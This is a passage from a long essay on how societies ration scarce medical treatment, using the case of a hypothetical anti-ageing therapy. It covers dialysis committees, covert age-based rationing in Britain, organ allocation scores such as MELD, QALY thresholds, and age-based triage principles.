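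This is a serious argument, but it depends heavily on the claim that "nobody else could save" the surgeon's patients. Hospitals replace surgeons, and if her successor would save nine of the ten, she contributes one life a year and the coin toss loses half a life a year on average. The same is true of most scientists, whose discoveries someone else would often have made a few years later.

A committee would also have to predict contributions, and even medical results are hard to predict. In a 1980 experiment described in Halper's *Life and Death in a Welfare State* (1985), 25 British kidney specialists each had to reject 10 of 40 imaginary patients. All 25 agreed on only 13 patients, whom they accepted. Six of the patients they rejected most often were based on real patients whom doctors had treated successfully. If specialists do this badly in their own field, seven laymen are unlikely to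 predict careers well.

Someone kept out of university by poverty or prejudice has fewer achievements to show, so Rescher's scheme would also deny them a place on the machine. Other critics, including the ethicist James Childress, object to ranking people by their usefulness at all and would choose at random.

A narrower version of Rescher's argument survives these replies. In 2009 advisers to the US Centers for Disease Control drafted guidance on who should get a ventilator in a severe flu pandemic. Sanford reports that they rejected judging patients by their overall worth, with the outcry over Seattle explicitly in mind. They did not rule out priority for health workers whose recovery would save other patients, but called it "highly controversial" and wanted good evidence that it was necessary and would work. That seems the right test. An intensive-care nurse who recovers in two weeks and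 returns to an understaffed ward will save lives that can be counted. Very few people have such a claim, and it lasts only as long as the emergency.

### How British doctors refused older patients

Britain had no committee like Seattle's. The National Health Service paid for nearly all dialysis out of fixed budgets. The health ministry started with a small network of kidney units in the 1960s, and after 1971 it left the regions to fund any expansion. No official rule excluded older people, but doctors acted as gatekeepers. A patient could reach a kidney specialist only if a general practitioner, and usually a hospital consultant as well, agreed to refer them.

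The Office of Health Economics (1980), a British research body, reported how many people per million in each age group started treatment in 1978.

| Age | United Kingdom | West Germany | France | Italy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15–24 | 17.7 | 13.1 | 13.9 | 12.5 |
| 35–44 | 33.1 | 41.7 | 34.2 | 37.2 |
| 45–54 | 43.5 | 58.8 | 59.8 | 55.7 |
| 55–64 | 22.7 | 71.3 | 69.5 | 69.5 |
| 65–74 | 3.5 | 49.9 | 56.6 | 52.2 |
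| 75 and over | 0 | 8.6 | 17.6 | 7.3 |

A British 20-year-old was more likely to get treatment than a German one, but a British 70-year-old was only about one-fifteenth as likely. Hansard (1981), the record of Parliament, reports that 19 Britons aged 65 to 74 started treatment in 1978, compared with 350 West Germans and 306 French. At the French rate, about 290 more Britons of that age would have started treatment that year.

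Part of the explanation is that Britain relied on transplants and home dialysis, which were cheaper than hospital treatment. England had eight hospital dialysis stations per million people, while about 50 was typical in Western Europe. Doctors generally thought older people unsuitable for transplants, and older people found it harder to learn to run a machine at home. So a decision about facilities and spending excluded most older patients without any official having to decide that their lives mattered less.

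Doctors' own judgements also limited who was treated. A general practitioner might recognise one case of kidney failure in ten years, and many GPs had an outdated idea of who could benefit. Halper quotes a consultant who said he had always referred patients "on merit" but had decided for himself who was meritorious. Stanley Shaldon, who started one of the first British programmes, wrote in 1966 that the best candidates were married, with young children, a stable home, a sedentary job, private transport and a telephone. UK Kidney History's *Starting and stopping dialysis* reproduces his list. Some of these criteria made practical sense, because a patient whose home machine failed would have to get to hospital quickly. But Shaldon's list, which did not need a committee to produce it, describes much the same person as the Seattle committee preferred.

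Doctors then told rejected patients that they were medically unsuitable. UK Kidney History, whose contributors include specialists who worked through the period, calls this "covert rationing", because the real reason was usually that the unit was full. One specialist, A. J. Wing, admitted to The Times in 1980 that "some of us have to tell lies to older patients", for example that their hearts were too weak for dialysis. Most patients accepted what they were told, but one man who didn't took a train to London and went to the emergency department of a teaching hospital that had a dialysis unit.

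Ministers could say that doctors decided who got dialysis. When an MP asked in 1983 which age groups were ineligible, the junior health minister John Patten replied that the decision was "a clinical one for the doctor concerned" (Hansard, 1983). The doctors reasonably blamed the budget, and Halper thought that this left nobody accountable.

The British method spared dying people from pleading for their lives before strangers, and spared most of them from knowing that a machine could have saved them. But a patient who doesn't know that the problem is money can't try another hospital, raise funds or complain to an MP. Seattle's age limit was stricter than anything in Britain, but because it was an actual rule, a man of the wrong age could bring a lawyer and dispute it. Secrecy also made it easy to do nothing about the shortage, even though Halper estimated that Britain could have treated virtually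 everyone for perhaps less than £10 a year from each taxpayer.

Treatment did expand, and people over 50 rose from 9 per cent of new British patients in 1971 to 38 per cent in 1981. Even so, the 1981 treatment rate for men aged 65 to 74 was only a sixth of West Germany's, and for women it was about a ninth. Feehally (2025) reports in *Harveian Oration 2025* that journalists and patients' groups turned the refusals into a scandal, and that in 1991 kidney specialists obtained the first written guarantee from a health secretary. It promised treatment for 40 new patients a year per million people under 65, but still did not cover older people.

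### Why societies move between open and hidden choice

Guido Calabresi and Philip Bobbitt, two American legal scholars, tried to explain this kind of behaviour in their 1978 book *Tragic Choices*. They separate a society's first decision, how much of a scarce good to provide, from its second, who will get it. Most societies say that life is beyond price, so they contradict themselves in public if they buy too few machines and then openly choose who will die.

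Calabresi and Bobbitt argue that every way of deciding who gets a scarce resource protects some values by sacrificing others. A committee can consider each person's circumstances, but it has to rank human beings. A market lets people decide for themselves what to pay, but leaves out the poor. A lottery treats everyone alike, but ignores differences that most people care about. When doctors choose in private, the public doesn't have to watch, but this sacrifices honesty and equal treatment for similar patients. People gradually notice what their society's method sacrifices and press for another, then come to see what that one sacrifices too. Calabresi and Bobbitt therefore expect societies to keep changing methods rather than settle on one.

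Dialysis supports about half of this theory. Publicity made the Seattle committee notorious, and in Britain the discovery of hidden refusals caused a scandal. But both countries responded by buying more machines, rather than by retreating to secrecy in America or appointing committees of laymen in Britain. They could because dialysis was limited by money, or as Halper puts it, because society itself had imposed the scarcity.

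Rationing continues where governments haven't found the money to treat everyone. Some South African public hospitals still use committees, now with written categories. *Use of the 'Accountability for Reasonableness' Approach to Improve Fairness* (2016) reports seven years of decisions by one such committee, which accepted 277 of 1,101 patients with kidney failure. It accepted 132 of the 134 patients in the highest category and 142 of the 527 in the middle one, and refused 438 of the 440 in the lowest. The written rules therefore settled about half of the cases almost automatically, a large improvement on Seattle, but the other half still depended on judgement. *Transplantation Improves Patient Survival in a PD-first Program in South Africa* (2026) describes another hospital, where the reasons for refusing middle-category patients included poor socioeconomic status.

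Medical staff can also favor some patients informally, even under a public rule. *Exploring Early Barriers to Kidney Transplant* (McDonnell, Idler and Wilk, 2024) reports interviews with 39 people who work with American dialysis patients. Most said they referred everyone for a transplant, but in practice they gave more of their time, teaching and advocacy to patients they considered "ideal".

If a gerotherapy were in short supply for decades, no government could end the argument by paying to treat everyone, and the swings that Calabresi and Bobbitt describe might well continue as long as the shortage lasted. Hidden refusal would be especially tempting. The Office of Health Economics suspected that some deaths from kidney failure were recorded on British death certificates as heart disease. Deaths from lack of a gerotherapy would be far harder to spot. A doctor could tell a woman of 75 that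 the treatment didn't suit her, and if she died of a stroke six years later, nobody would connect her death to the refusal.

### Leaders, founders and scientists

If a committee had to choose who first received a treatment that added 50 healthy years, and it weighed contribution as Rescher proposed, it might start with heads of government, founders of large companies and leading scientists. The case for weighing contribution looks stronger here than it did for dialysis, because a brilliant physicist would gain 50 years of work rather than ten.

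But the committee would be deciding who goes first, and most people would probably survive a wait of several years. A 70-year-old scientist in a rich country who waited five years would have roughly a 10 per cent chance of dying in the meantime, and a 40-year-old would have a far smaller one. A flu vaccine can keep a nurse at work next week, whereas a gerotherapy mostly affects who is alive in 20 years' time. Giving indispensable people priority would therefore matter a great deal if the shortage lasted 35 years, or if they were already old and frail. In most other cases, the public would lose little by making them wait their turn.

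The same committee could also reach the opposite verdict. If doing good to others counts in a person's favour, doing harm must count against them, and the people who could do the most good with 50 more years could often do the most harm. Many rulers who could not be voted out have lost power only when they died. A founder who controls a company that everyone depends on might keep that control for a century. Someone who takes social worth seriously could conclude that such people should come last or never get the treatment. Whether long-lived rulers govern worse is an empirical question, but the committee would have to answer it for each person.

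An investor might call a founder irreplaceable because the whole company depends on one person, and a regulator might call the founder dangerous for the same reason. No measurement can show which of them is right, so the result depends on who is judging. In Seattle the medical society appointed the judges, and an aircraft worker with failing kidneys had no power over them. A president, by contrast, may appoint the health minister, who appoints the committee, and the head of a company that makes the treatment may employ the only experts who understand it. Removing names from the files wouldn't help much if they still listed occupations, since "head of state" would identify the patient.

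Under a dictator, the committee would certainly judge the dictator indispensable. It would probably also judge opposition leaders dangerous, so a rule meant to keep tyrants from living for centuries would be used to deny life extension to their critics. In a democracy the pressure on the committee would be gentler and would come through party loyalty, donations and fame. It could still build up over time, because the people the first committee favoured would be alive and in office decades later to help choose the next one.

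A powerful person could try to corrupt any rule, but outsiders can check the facts behind a rule based on age or illness. A birth certificate, old school records and people's memories can expose a lie about a date of birth. If a committee falsely reports that a minister is indispensable, outsiders can't tell that report from an honest one.

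## Ranking patients by medical need and expected benefit

American transplant doctors have spent forty years replacing judgements of patients' worth with scores calculated from blood tests and medical records. The national transplant network publishes the formulas, so a patient who doubts the ranking can check the arithmetic, which the chemist and the accountant who lost out in Seattle could not do.

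### The 1984 Act and the national list

In the early 1980s a new drug, ciclosporin, made patients much less likely to reject transplanted organs, and demand for organs rose quickly. In 1983 a Virginia doctor, Barry Jacobs, announced a plan to buy kidneys from poor people and sell them to patients. The next year Congress passed the National Organ Transplant Act, which made buying or selling an organ a crime and created a single national body, the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), to match organs with patients. PolicyRisk's *Organ Transplant Policy and NOTA* reports about 46,000 transplants a year and a waiting list of more than 100,000 people.

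The network ranks only the people a hospital has put on the list, so doctors still control who is considered. *When Altruism Is Not Enough* (Satel and Hippen, 2007) reported that only about one in five American dialysis patients was waiting for a kidney. Some of the others were too ill for surgery and some had never been referred, but nobody knew how many.

### How the liver score works

Before 2002 the network sorted liver patients into a few broad classes, partly by whether they were at home, in hospital or in intensive care. Within each class, those who had waited longest came first. Doctors could move a patient up by admitting them to intensive care, and people had good reason to join the list long before they needed a liver.

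In February 2002 the network switched to the Model for End-Stage Liver Disease, or MELD, which estimates how likely a patient is to die soon without a transplant. The original version used three blood tests. Bilirubin is a pigment that a healthy liver clears from the blood. INR measures how slowly blood clots, and rises when the liver stops making clotting proteins. Creatinine is a waste product that builds up when the kidneys fail, as they often do in severe liver disease. Wade, in *MELD Score (Model For End-Stage Liver Disease) (12 and older) From MDCalc*, reproduces the original formula:

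MELD = 10 × [0.957 ln(creatinine) + 0.378 ln(bilirubin) + 1.120 ln(INR) + 0.643]

Here ln is the natural logarithm, so a rise in bilirubin from 2 to 4 adds as many points as a rise from 10 to 20.

The version in force since July 2023, MELD 3.0, also counts sodium, the blood protein albumin, and the patient's sex. The University of Washington's *Model for End-Stage Liver Disease (MELD) 3.0 for ages 12 and older* gives it as:

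MELD 3.0 = 1.33 (if female) + 4.56 ln(bilirubin) + 0.82 (137 − sodium) − 0.24 (137 − sodium) ln(bilirubin) + 9.09 ln(INR) + 11.14 ln(creatinine) + 1.85 (3.5 − albumin) − 1.83 (3.5 − albumin) ln(creatinine) + 6

Take two imaginary patients, Ms A and Mr B.

| | Ms A | Mr B |
|---|---|---|
| Bilirubin (mg/dL) | 3.0 | 8.0 |
| INR | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| Creatinine (mg/dL) | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Sodium (mmol/L) | 134 | 130 |
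| Albumin (g/dL) | 3.0 | 2.5 |

Putting these values into the formula, term by term, gives:

Ms A: 1.33 + 5.01 + 2.46 − 0.79 + 3.69 + 0 + 0.93 − 0 + 6 ≈ 18.6, which rounds to 19

Mr B: 0 + 9.48 + 5.74 − 3.49 + 7.17 + 7.72 + 1.85 − 1.27 + 6 ≈ 33.2, which rounds to 33

A second formula converts the MELD score into a chance of surviving 90 days: 0.946 raised to the power e^(0.17698 × MELD − 3.56). This is about 96 per cent for Ms A and about 58 per cent for Mr B. If a liver suits them both and they live equally near the donor, Mr B gets it. Whether a patient has children or goes to church does not affect the decision.

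New registrations fell by about 12 per cent in the first year of MELD, mainly among people with low scores, who no longer gained anything by signing up early. Deaths on the waiting list fell by only about 3.5 per cent. Survival after surgery hardly changed, although surgeons were operating on sicker patients. The small fall in deaths is not surprising, because a better ranking can direct livers to patients who cannot wait but does not increase the number of livers.

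### Who the liver score missed

The original score underestimated the danger to many women. Creatinine comes from muscle, and women on average have less muscle, so a woman with failing kidneys could have the same creatinine level as a man whose kidneys worked better. OPTN's *Improving Liver Allocation* explains that the 1.33 points for women are meant to correct this. The network also lowered the score's cap on creatinine from 4.0 to 3.0.

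In the following year, the share of women who died or became too sick for a transplant within 90 days of registering fell from 14.4 to 9.1 per cent, and women's share of transplants rose from 37.0 to 41.7 per cent, according to Hep, a magazine about liver disease. New technology increased the supply of usable livers over the same period, so the formula can't explain all of the fall in deaths, but a larger supply alone wouldn't explain why women received a larger share of the livers.

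Blood tests also fail to show how urgently some patients need a transplant. Someone with early liver cancer may have a low MELD score but a tumour that will soon be too large for a transplant to cure. Doctors can ask a review board for a higher "exception" score, which is usually based on the typical score at which hospitals near the donor perform transplants. The network last revised those typical scores in March 2026, according to OPTN's *Updated Median MELD at Transplant Scores in Effect March 25* (2026). The board therefore still judges cases that the formula handles badly, but it considers the patient's tumour rather than their character.

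### Adding expected benefit for lungs and kidneys

MELD predicts only how patients will fare without a transplant. A surgeon who followed it strictly might give a liver to someone who would die within months even with the transplant, while a patient who could have lived another 20 years became too sick to receive one.

The lung score that the network used from 2005 to 2023 tried to avoid this. Statisticians estimated how many days of the next year a patient would live with a transplant and without one, then calculated:

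raw score = days with a transplant − 2 × days without one

Suppose one patient would live 20 days without new lungs and 60 with them, a second would live 100 days without and 300 with, and a third 250 without and 340 with. Their scores are 20, 100 and −160, so the second patient goes first, ahead of the one who is closest to death but would gain only 40 days. Urgency still counts for more than survival after the transplant, because the formula doubles the days a patient would live without one.

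That factor of two was a moral choice, and in March 2023 the network made a different one, giving up to 25 points out of 100 for urgency and up to 25 for expected survival over the five years after surgery. The remaining points go to children, past organ donors, patients who are hard to match, and patients closer to the donated lungs. OPTN's *Policies* lists later revisions to the survival estimates behind both scores, and this system remained in force in 2026.

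Kidney patients can usually survive on dialysis, so urgency matters less and the debate has been about benefit. Satel and Hippen reported that only 26 per cent of Americans who started dialysis between 65 and 74 were alive five years later, whereas half of those aged 20 to 44 were alive after ten. Older people were therefore more likely to die waiting and would also get fewer years from a new kidney. When the network considered ranking everyone by expected benefit, Satel and Hippen objected that this would discriminate against older patients. The network's kidney committee also worried that if older patients lost access to good kidneys, many hospitals would start accepting poorer ones for them, according to *Kidney Appendix B*, a record of the committee's discussions.

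*New national allocation policy for deceased donor kidneys in the United States* (2014) describes the compromise the network reached in 2013. One score predicts how long a donated kidney will last. Another predicts how long a patient will live after a transplant, using age, diabetes, time on dialysis and any earlier transplant, the same factors that SCOT's *Kidney Allocation Policy* (2025) lists for Saudi Arabia. The best 20 per cent of kidneys go first to the 20 per cent of adults predicted to live longest, though no statistical finding justified that particular cutoff. For the other kidneys, the Organ Donation Alliance explains, the patient's survival score is not used, and priority depends mostly on time since starting dialysis, along with how hard the patient is to match. These were still the main rules in 2026.

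### Race in the kidney formulas

Kidney specialists estimate how much blood the kidneys filter each minute from a patient's creatinine, age and sex. Until 2022, many laboratories multiplied the result by 1.159 if the patient was Black, because Black participants in earlier studies had, on average, more creatinine at the same kidney function. An American adult who is not on dialysis starts to build up waiting time for a transplant when the estimate falls to 20.

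A patient whose unadjusted estimate was 18 could join the queue unless he was Black. The laboratory multiplied a Black patient's estimate by 1.159 and reported about 20.9, which was too high to qualify. He had to wait until his unadjusted estimate fell to about 17.3. If it was falling by two units a year, he would start building up waiting time 1.4 years later than a white patient with the same blood test results.

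The network banned the adjustment in July 2022, and from January 2023 it required hospitals to correct the waiting times of Black patients whom the adjustment had delayed. By March 2024, hospitals had corrected the records of more than 14,000 people, who gained an average of two years of waiting time.

The donor's race also counted. In the old index of kidney quality, a higher score meant a kidney was less likely to last. OPTN (2025) reports that the score rose by up to 20 per cent if the donor was Black, and by a similar amount if the donor had hepatitis C. In October 2024 the network dropped hepatitis C from the index because doctors can now cure it, and race because it is a poor proxy for genetic differences.

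The network therefore stopped adjusting for race at about the time it began adjusting the liver score for sex. Both adjustments used a group average to interpret levels of the same substance, and both were wrong for many individuals, since some women are more muscular than most men. One difference is that the points for women helped a group that had died more often under the old score, while the race adjustment delayed a group that already had more kidney failure and fewer transplants. That is a good reason to treat the two differently, but it rests on a judgment about fairness. Statisticians can't settle who should bear the harm of wrong predictions by measuring how well a variable predicts death.

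### Cost per QALY in England

Organ scores rank patients for organs, whose supply money cannot quickly increase. When money is the limit, a health service has to compare treatments for different diseases. In England, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) does this by assessing how much each treatment costs for every QALY it adds.

Suppose a new drug costs £40,000 more than current care. It raises the health weight of a patient's remaining three years from 0.5 to 0.6 and adds two more years at 0.7. The gain is 3 × 0.1 + 2 × 0.7 = 1.7 QALYs, so the drug costs about £23,500 more per QALY gained.

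NICE normally recommends a treatment that costs less than £25,000 per QALY, provided the evidence is sound. Between £25,000 and £35,000 it looks more closely at uncertainty and at benefits the calculation leaves out, and above £35,000 it needs an even stronger case. For very rare diseases the limit starts at £100,000. The government raised the ordinary range from £20,000 to £30,000 to its current level, the first such change since NICE began work 26 years earlier. NICE expects to approve three to five more medicines a year as a result. Regulations that took effect on 24 March 2026 let ministers set the threshold, according to the UK government (2026).

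NICE also gives extra weight to severe conditions, which combines need with benefit much as the lung score does. It compares the future QALYs of people with the disease with those of the general population of the same age and sex. If patients lose at least 12 QALYs, or 85 per cent of those they could have expected, each QALY gained counts as 1.2. If they lose at least 18, or 95 per cent, it counts as 1.7.

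### The disability objection

Suppose the public, when surveyed, values a year of using a wheelchair at 0.7 of a year in full health. Two people catch pneumonia, and the same drug would give each 20 more years. The one who can walk would gain 20 quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), and the wheelchair user 14. If a hospital could treat only one and ranked them by QALYs, it would let the wheelchair user die because they were already disabled. The philosopher John Harris called this "double jeopardy" in 1987.

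The source of the weights makes the objection stronger. NICE takes them from a representative sample of the British public, most of whom have never lived with the condition they are rating, and disabled people often rate their own lives higher than outsiders do. American politicians have taken the objection seriously. In 1992 the federal government rejected Oregon's plan to rank treatments for poor patients, partly because the plan had used such ratings. A 2010 law stops Medicare, the public insurer for older people, from using cost-per-QALY thresholds to decide what it covers.

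Defenders reply that a health service needs some measure of quality, or a drug that relieved severe pain without lengthening life would count for nothing. NICE also uses QALYs to compare treatments for groups of patients, not to rank individuals. Refusing to count costs means ignoring other patients. *NICE's new methods* defends the approach because it considers both the patients who will get a new drug and those who will lose care to fund it. Patients who lose care rarely campaign, because they don't know they are the ones affected. When NICE rejected lumacaftor–ivacaftor, a cystic fibrosis treatment, patients and politicians pressed the NHS until it negotiated a confidential discount.

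These are good replies when officials are choosing which treatments to fund. NICE's other safeguard is to value a QALY equally whoever gains it, but this does not meet the objection, because the disabled patient gains fewer QALYs. The defence fails if officials use QALYs to choose among individuals, as they might with a scarce gerotherapy. A treatment that added 60 years would count as 60 QALYs for a person in full health and 42 for a wheelchair user who wanted those years just as much. A scheme that ranks people by benefit could avoid this by counting every year of life gained as one year, whatever the person's health.

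### Whether ageing is a medical need

Some philosophers define disease as a failure of the body to work normally for a person's age and sex. By this definition, a man of 80 with arteries typical for his age is healthy, and a drug to make them younger is an enhancement that a health service has no duty to provide. Regulators do not class ageing as a disease either. Sarah McKiddy's *Aging Is Bad for You?* (AMA Journal of Ethics, 2025) reports a broad consensus among specialists in ageing against treating a natural process as a medical problem. The World Health Organization planned to list "old age" in its catalogue of diseases but changed the wording after protests raising this objection.

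But doctors already treat many conditions that are normal for a patient's age. More than half of Americans over 80 have cataracts or have had surgery for them, and eye surgeons operate even though clouded lenses are typical at that age. If medical need means how badly off people will be or how soon they will die without treatment, then ageing creates more of it than any disease. The definition based on normal function may be useful in pathology, but it is a weak reason to deny someone treatment that would prevent blindness or death.

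A better argument for caution is that the money could do more good elsewhere. In the same issue of the AMA Journal of Ethics, the physician Eric Larson points out that the dementia drug lecanemab costs $26,500 a year and that the benefits of such drugs are mostly too small for patients to notice. He would rather spend the money on prevention. His argument would apply to a gerotherapy that added a few months of life, but hardly to one that added decades.

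Companies will probably avoid the dispute by seeking approval for one disease at a time, as Life Biosciences is doing with glaucoma. The first people entitled to a gerotherapy would then be those diagnosed with the disease it was approved to treat. If that disease were heart failure, a healthy 60-year-old who wanted the drug would have a strong reason to find a doctor willing to diagnose an early case.

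Even a health service that accepted ageing as a need would find it hard to rank people by it. NICE's severity rule, for example, gives extra weight based on how much health patients lose compared with other people their age. Those people are ageing too, so the average loss from ageing is zero, and the rule would give no extra weight to the process behind most deaths in England.

### Need and benefit when everyone is ageing

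The one remaining difference between candidates is how near they are to death. A version of MELD for ageing would put the oldest and frailest first. Whether that makes sense depends on what the treatment does.

Suppose first that the treatment stops ageing without reversing it, so a person's yearly risk of death stays where it was on the day of treatment. Assume that this risk is 2 per cent at age 70 and doubles every eight years without treatment. If the yearly risk is constant at m, average remaining life is 1/m years, as in Bostrom's calculation.

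| Age at treatment | Yearly risk of death | Average years left, untreated | Average years left, treated | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 54 | 0.5% | 29 | 200 | 171 |
| 70 | 2% | 16 | 50 | 34 |
| 86 | 8% | 7 | 12.5 | about 5 |

Ranking by need puts the 86-year-old first, while ranking by benefit puts the 54-year-old first by a very large margin. The 54-year-old would lose about 16 years of expected life by waiting a year, because the treatment would then fix the risk of death at a higher level. The 86-year-old would lose about one year. In organ allocation, the patient closest to death usually loses the most by waiting, but here the younger patient does.

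Now suppose that the treatment restores everyone to the condition of a 30-year-old. The 86-year-old would gain about as much as anyone, and has an 8 per cent chance of dying before next year's supply arrives, compared with 0.5 per cent for the 54-year-old. Ranking by need and ranking by benefit both favour the 86-year-old, and treating the frailest first would save the most life.

Officials would probably have to choose between these rankings before they knew which kind of treatment they had, because the early trials would be too short to show this. A score weighted towards benefit would depend heavily on a guess about the treatment's effects in later decades. For the first few years it would be safer to rank by the risk of dying soon, which doctors can measure, and to change the rule if longer trials showed that younger people were losing more by waiting.

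### Epigenetic clocks as a score

Officials who wanted a more precise measure than date of birth might use epigenetic clocks, which estimate biological age from chemical marks on DNA. One of the first, published by Steve Horvath in 2013, combined 353 sites on the genome and typically came within about four years of a person's actual age. The gap between the two ages would help rank patients if it predicts who will die sooner, whereas a clock that always matched actual age would add nothing to the date of birth.

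The gap between a patient's DNA age and calendar age helps predict death, but each year of that gap adds much less risk than a year of calendar age. Riccardo Marioni and colleagues reported in 2015 that, across four studies of older people, those whose DNA looked five years older than they were had a 21 per cent higher risk of death. Five extra calendar years raise the risk by about 54 per cent, if it doubles every eight years.

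Measurement error is a more serious problem for a score that would decide who is treated. When Albert Higgins-Chen and colleagues compared repeated tests of the same blood samples in 2022, results from some well-known clocks differed by as much as nine years. Newer methods reduced the difference to a year or two. The AMA Journal of Ethics describes an imaginary healthy man of 56 whose test puts him at 65. On one of the older clocks, laboratory noise alone could produce that gap. The philosophers Michael Hauskeller and Liam Shore, who discuss the case, call biological age a fiction because the number depends on which marks, tissue and method of calculation the company uses. A person's heart, for example, may come out younger than their liver.

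Applicants could also manipulate the result. If looking old brought priority, they could take several tests and submit the oldest result, or get tested just after an operation, since researchers have found that major surgery raises some clock readings for a few days. Smoking raises them too, so the rule would reward people for damaging their health. If the scheme favoured those with the most to gain, applicants would try to look young instead. MELD has a similar weakness, which some German doctors exploited by reporting dialysis that had never happened. But bilirubin and INR come from routine tests that a second hospital can repeat, whereas many clock companies keep their algorithms secret. Hauskeller and Shore warn that a company could adjust its results to sell supplements, and it could do the same for a customer who wanted an earlier place in the queue.

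A clock would raise the same questions as the race adjustment. In another article in that issue, Abby Rud and Diya Uberoi report that clock readings vary with social background, partly because of stress, poor housing and lack of health care. Poorer people would then move up a list ranked by need but down one ranked by remaining healthy life.

Before NICE accepts a laboratory result in place of survival, it sensibly asks for good evidence, preferably from several randomised trials, that a treatment's effect on the result predicts its effect on how long or how well people live. No epigenetic clock has met that standard for a gerotherapy. Until one does, age and ordinary measures of frailty, such as walking speed, would be fairer than a clock and easier to check.

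### Sixty healthy years at £25,000 each

Suppose that a single treatment gives a 70-year-old 60 more years in full health, after the 16 that person would have lived anyway. At £25,000 per QALY, 60 QALYs would justify a price of £1.5 million. But NICE counts future health for less than present health, reducing it by 3.5 per cent for each year of delay. The extra years run from year 17 to year 76, so their present value is:

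1/1.035¹⁷ + 1/1.035¹⁸ + … + 1/1.035⁷⁶ ≈ 14.4 QALYs

After discounting, the treatment could cost about £360,000 per person and still meet the threshold of £25,000 per QALY. NICE can use a discount rate of 1.5 per cent if patients would otherwise die or live with very severe impairment, the treatment is likely to restore them to full or nearly full health, and the benefit should last a very long time. If a committee decided that ageing qualified, the gain would rise to 31 QALYs and the acceptable price to about £775,000.

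More than half a million people reach 70 in England each year. Treating them all at £360,000 each would cost at least £180 billion, and the English health budget is roughly £200 billion. Treating the roughly eight million people already over 70 at the same price would cost about as much as the British economy produces in a year.

The treatment passes the test because the threshold is based on small changes in spending. NICE bases its judgement on the care that the NHS would have to give up to pay for something new. Managers can find £40 million by cutting services that do little good for their cost, but to find £180 billion they would have to close maternity wards and stop emergency surgery, which produce QALYs for far less than £25,000 each. Spending that much on the gerotherapy would therefore lose far more health elsewhere than the threshold implies.

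The NHS faced a smaller version of this problem with new drugs that cure hepatitis C. NICE found them cost-effective in 2015, but about 160,000 people in England had the infection and a course cost tens of thousands of pounds. The NHS paid to treat about 10,000 patients in the first full year, starting with the sickest. Under NICE's current procedure, if a medicine is likely to cost the NHS more than £40 million in any of its first three years, the NHS can negotiate with the company and ask to delay full funding, normally for up to three years.

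£40 million would treat about 111 people at £360,000 each. When the health service applies to delay full funding, it must propose how to phase the money in. But half a million 70-year-olds would have passed the same cost-effectiveness test, which provides no basis for choosing which 111 to treat first.

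## Ranking patients by age and years already lived

Age is the simplest way to choose among people who would all benefit from a treatment. Officials can check a date of birth in minutes, and most people feel that a death at 25 is a greater loss than a death at 85. The fair innings argument and the complete lives system both build on that feeling. Their supporters were mostly thinking of patients who would soon die without treatment. Most people who wanted a gerotherapy would live for years or decades without it, so their current age would be a much poorer guide to the age at which they would otherwise die.

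### The fair innings argument

John Harris set out the "fair innings" argument, named after a turn at batting in cricket, in his 1985 book *The Value of Life*. In this view, some span of years, perhaps 70 or 80, is long enough for a person to do most of what people hope to do. Everyone has a claim to that much, and any years beyond it are a bonus. If a hospital can save either a 20-year-old or an 80-year-old, and each would then live equally long and equally well, it should save the 20-year-old.

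Harris later became one of the argument's critics. *Intimations of Immortality* (Harris, 2002), a lecture on life-extending treatments, distinguishes two versions of it. One treats 70 years as a fair share of life, while the other holds that people need about that long to complete a life, which might include having children and seeing them grow up. Nelson Mandela was 71 when he left prison in 1990, so he had already had his share of years, but the work that ended apartheid and made him president was still to come. If completeness is what matters, officials would have to examine each person's life rather than just check their age, and they would soon be asking the same questions as the Seattle committee.

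In 1997, the health economist Alan Williams quantified the argument by measuring a fair innings in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), so that decades of illness count as well as an early death. He proposed giving extra weight to health gains for people who would otherwise fall short. *Towards Longer Lives* (Wareham, 2012), a doctoral thesis on the ethics of drugs against ageing, quotes Williams's view that anyone who gets more than the normal span is "living on borrowed time".

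Williams's method gives extra weight to poor people and to men, because both groups die younger on average. In 2005 Williams and Aki Tsuchiya asked in an article whether men's shorter lives meant they were being treated unfairly. Many people who welcome priority for the poor would object to priority for men, though the arithmetic is the same. To favor the poor but not men, they would have to say that the cause of a short life matters too, for instance because poverty is an injustice that society could have prevented.

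### The complete lives system

Persad, Wertheimer and Emanuel (2009), in *Principles for allocation of scarce medical interventions*, examined eight simple rules for allocation and found none sufficient. Their system combines five considerations. It favours younger people, people who would live longest after treatment, and choices that save the most lives. It uses a lottery when candidates are roughly equal, and in some public health emergencies it favours people whose work will save others.

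Priority in this system rises through childhood, is highest between about 15 and 40, and then falls. A strict youngest-first rule would send most of a scarce treatment to infants, which Persad and colleagues think is wrong. They judge the death of a 20-year-old woman to be worse than that of a two-month-old girl, because the woman has a developed personality and, with other people's help, has begun projects she has not had time to finish.

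They also deny that favouring the young is like favouring a race or a sex. Everyone ages, so a rule that favours the young favours each person at some point. Someone who had to plan a lifetime's medical care in advance would sensibly put more of it into the early years, to improve their chance of reaching old age.

The philosophers Samuel Kerstein and Greg Bognar objected that the system discriminates unfairly against children and gives little practical guidance in the cases that matter most. The second objection is hard to answer, because Persad and colleagues themselves call it unclear whether to save one 20-year-old who would live another 60 years or three 70-year-olds who would live another ten each. Saving the 20-year-old saves more years, while saving the other three saves more lives, and the system counts both but gives no way to weigh one against the other. In *Standing By Our Principles*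 (2010), Persad, Wertheimer and Emanuel replied that their critics' proposal was closer to their own than it seemed. Kerstein and Bognar also put adolescents ahead of infants, though for a different reason. But they would treat the sickest first and take quality of life into account.

Nobody would give a gerotherapy to a baby, so the dispute over infants has little relevance here. The rest of the curve is very important because it gives a healthy 30-year-old much higher priority than a 70-year-old.

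### Age in the Covid-19 triage guidance

In March 2020 hospitals in several countries feared running out of intensive-care beds. Italy's society of anaesthetists advised that hospitals might eventually have to set an age limit for intensive care, to keep beds for patients who were more likely to survive and had more years left to live. In England, NICE told hospitals to assess the frailty of every adult they admitted. Disabled people pointed out that a frailty scale measures how much help someone needs with daily life, so a healthy young person with a disability could score as frail. Within a week NICE told doctors not to use the scale for people under 65 or for anyone with a stable long-term disability.

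American guidance gave age a smaller role. A model policy from the University of Pittsburgh ranked patients mainly by their chances of survival and used age to break ties, with age groups of 12 to 40, 41 to 60, 61 to 75 and over 75. The federal health department's civil rights office warned hospitals that the law forbids discrimination by age as well as by disability. Germany went further with a 2022 law that barred doctors from considering age and required them to consider only a patient's chance of surviving the current illness. The Constitutional Court struck it down in 2025 because the federal parliament had no power to pass it.

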